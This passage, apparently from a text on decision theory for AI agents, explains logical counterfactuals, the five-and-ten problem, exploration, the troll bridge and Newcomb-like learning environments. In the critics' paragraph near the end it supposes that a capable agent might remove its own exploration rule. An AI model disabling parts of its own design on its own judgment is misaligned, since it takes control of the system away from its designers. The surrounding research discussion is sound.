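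The same procedure is safe when it analyzes its own choice, because it looks for the best outcome first. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. It would then either take that action, contradicting the proof, or take another that provably leads to the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. But the procedure needs unlimited computing power, and it doesn't work when results depend on chance.

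An analyst can extrapolate from mildly ill patients to severely ill ones, or from a dose of 60 mg to one of 62 mg, if a known distance between cases limits how far their results can differ. There is no agreed distance between the actual world and an impossible one. Some impossible suppositions still seem to have sensible consequences. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, a mathematical conjecture that most experts think is false. If it were true, the encryption that protects the internet would probably fail, and that claim would still seem reasonable after someone proved that P ≠ NP. But formal logic alone gives no reason to prefer this consequence to any other.

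One proposal measures similarity by proof length. A consequence counts as genuine if it has a short proof from the supposition and the supposition has no short refutation. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where this test fails. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if the axioms prove that it yields 10.

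Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then the axioms would prove that action 1 has a payoff of 10. They would also prove that the agent took it, since this only requires following the program to the end. So they would prove that the payoff is 10, and therefore that the axioms are consistent. But Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. The axioms would therefore have to be inconsistent, and the payoff would be 0.

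This is a short proof that action 1 has a payoff of 0. If the axioms are consistent, there is no refutation of "the agent takes action 1" from them, so the proposal counts the payoff of 0 as genuine. But nearly all mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, in which case action 1 would have had a payoff of 10.

### Exploration as a cure

Randomization can fill gaps in a log, and it can also help an agent that reasons about itself. If the agent acts at random on a small share of occasions, every action has a positive probability. Probabilities conditional on each action are then defined, and the agent gets evidence that can correct its false beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant agree that an agent can learn realistic expectations this way if it faces similar choices often enough.

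Agents that rely on proofs can use a similar rule and immediately take any action they prove they won't take. An agent with consistent axioms never finds such a proof, because acting on it would make the proof's conclusion false. The rule therefore never makes the agent take a bad action, and it prevents the agent from dismissing the $10 by first proving that it won't take the money.

Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Suppose the agent receives a signal that contains useful facts about the world but also reveals whether it is exploring. If it uses the signal, it usually learns that it isn't exploring, and the other actions again have probability zero. It can compare all the actions if it ignores the signal, but then it loses the useful facts. The clinic's analyst had a similar problem with the recorded coin toss, but could leave the toss out without losing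 anything useful.

Exploration also shows only what happens when the agent takes an action at random. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but a person who steals as a matter of policy would not get the job. Exploration would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

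It can also make a good action look bad. Suppose an agent can stay on its side of a bridge, which is worth 0.5, or cross, which is worth 1. A troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses as an exploration, which makes that crossing worth 0. If all of the agent's crossings so far were explorations, the average result of crossing is 0. The agent then never crosses deliberately, although doing so would be worth 1.

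### Environments that respond to the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what happens when results depend directly on the policy as well as on the action. In their example, a self-driving car in an experiment drives carefully on randomly chosen days, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving then reduces accidents and adds little travel time. Once people know that a type of car always drives carefully, they may cut in front of it more often, making careful driving slower and less safe than in the experiment.

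The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem. A person can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. In one version by Bell and colleagues, the large sum is 10 and the small one is 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy and fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box.

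| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |

Taking both boxes is better by 5 in every row, but the overall average, 5 + 5p, is highest for an agent that always takes one box. Positivity holds in all three rows, and the averages for each action are accurate. If an analyst uses a log from the first row to estimate the value of "always take one box", importance weighting gives 1, but the true value is 10. The log covers both actions, but each action's result depends on the policy, and the log has data from only one policy.

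Bell and colleagues study agents that learn a value for each action, as in Q-learning. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning every action it takes is among the best available while that policy is in place. The proof assumes the agent eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The agent therefore can't settle on the best policy, which is worth 10, and if it settles at all, it gets 5.

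Exploration contributes to this result. An agent that takes one box 90% of the time learns that taking both boxes pays 14 on average and taking one pays 9. It shifts toward taking both, and its average payoff falls. If an agent stops exploring, the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this weaker condition, so an agent that never learned the value of taking both could keep the best policy.

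A ratifiable policy always exists if results change smoothly with the policy, but a learning agent may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, a person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find them. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose by a fair coin toss, which is worth 5 on average. An agent that takes the better-looking action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1 can't settle on this policy, and it averages only 1.8 whichever city it favors.

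An agent whose choices shift more gradually with its estimates can do better. In a variant of this problem, Bell and colleagues found that such an agent reliably learned the best mixture of the two cities if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions where even such an agent can't settle. The only ratifiable policy gives each action probability one-third, but whenever the agent gets close to that policy, learning pushes it away. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, simulated agents kept switching among the three moves. Bell and colleagues suspect that these agents would never settle but have not proved it.

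Agents could instead learn the value of whole policies, an approach that Bell and colleagues mention but do not test. The overall averages in the first two rows of the table are 5.5 and 7.5, and a straight line through them correctly predicts 10 for "always take one box". This too is extrapolation, from tried policies to an untried one, and it works here because the true relationship is linear.

A predictor that can't tell when the agent explores causes a further problem. Suppose it looks only at what the agent usually does, and the agent usually takes both boxes. The opaque box is then always empty, so an exploratory choice of one box pays 0, and the agent never discovers that always taking one box would pay 10. *Predictable Exploration* suggests letting a shorter computation make the decision, so that others can predict the exploration. Because this alone would make the agent less intelligent,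 the paper suggests using the short computation only to choose a policy, which then chooses the action.

### Whether a little noise is enough

Some people think that a small amount of noise solves the problem in practice, because real machines are never perfectly deterministic and so no action has a probability of exactly zero. When a theory needs exact answers, we can add noise, calculate the value of each action, and take the limit as the noise goes to zero, much as calculus handles a ratio of two quantities that both approach zero. Systems that learn from repeated decisions have to explore anyway. An environment like the troll's bridge may also be an unfair test, since it penalizes the randomness that makes experiments informative.

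But the limit can depend on where the noise comes from. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays damage its circuits, and which therefore associates that action with being damaged. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 only after such damage, and repairs cost $8. The $10 then appears to be worth $2, however rare the damage is, and the agent keeps taking the $5. If the agent also takes the $10 at random in 1% of cases, and because of damage in 0.01%, the estimate rises to $9.92. Deliberate randomization therefore makes the estimate nearly correct if it is much more common than the damage.

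Uncertainty about the situation has a similar weakness. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can repeat the faulty reasoning within that 95%. Dividing by a small probability also magnifies errors, as large importance weights do. If the agent takes the $10 with probability 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the estimated value by $1.

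Critics go further and argue that good decisions shouldn't need exploration. In a series of decisions, a poor choice can provide information for later ones, but in a single decision, occasionally taking a worse action only keeps the agent's calculations defined. Some mistakes are also irreversible. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps. A capable agent might therefore remove its own exploration rule. Critics would prefer a theory that relies on the agent's uncertainty before it finishes thinking, when it might still find a good argument for any option.

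The case for noise is convincing for systems that make many reversible decisions in an environment that doesn't respond to their policies. The designers of the website in the previous section, for example, don't need to solve the five-and-ten problem. Randomizing single actions isn't enough when other people or programs can predict the system, because the log then lacks data on the policies that matter. Randomization also leaves the theoretical question open. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people easily take the $10, even if they are sure they will and can imagine taking the $5 only by supposing something absurd, such as having gone blind. No formal theory yet explains how they do it.
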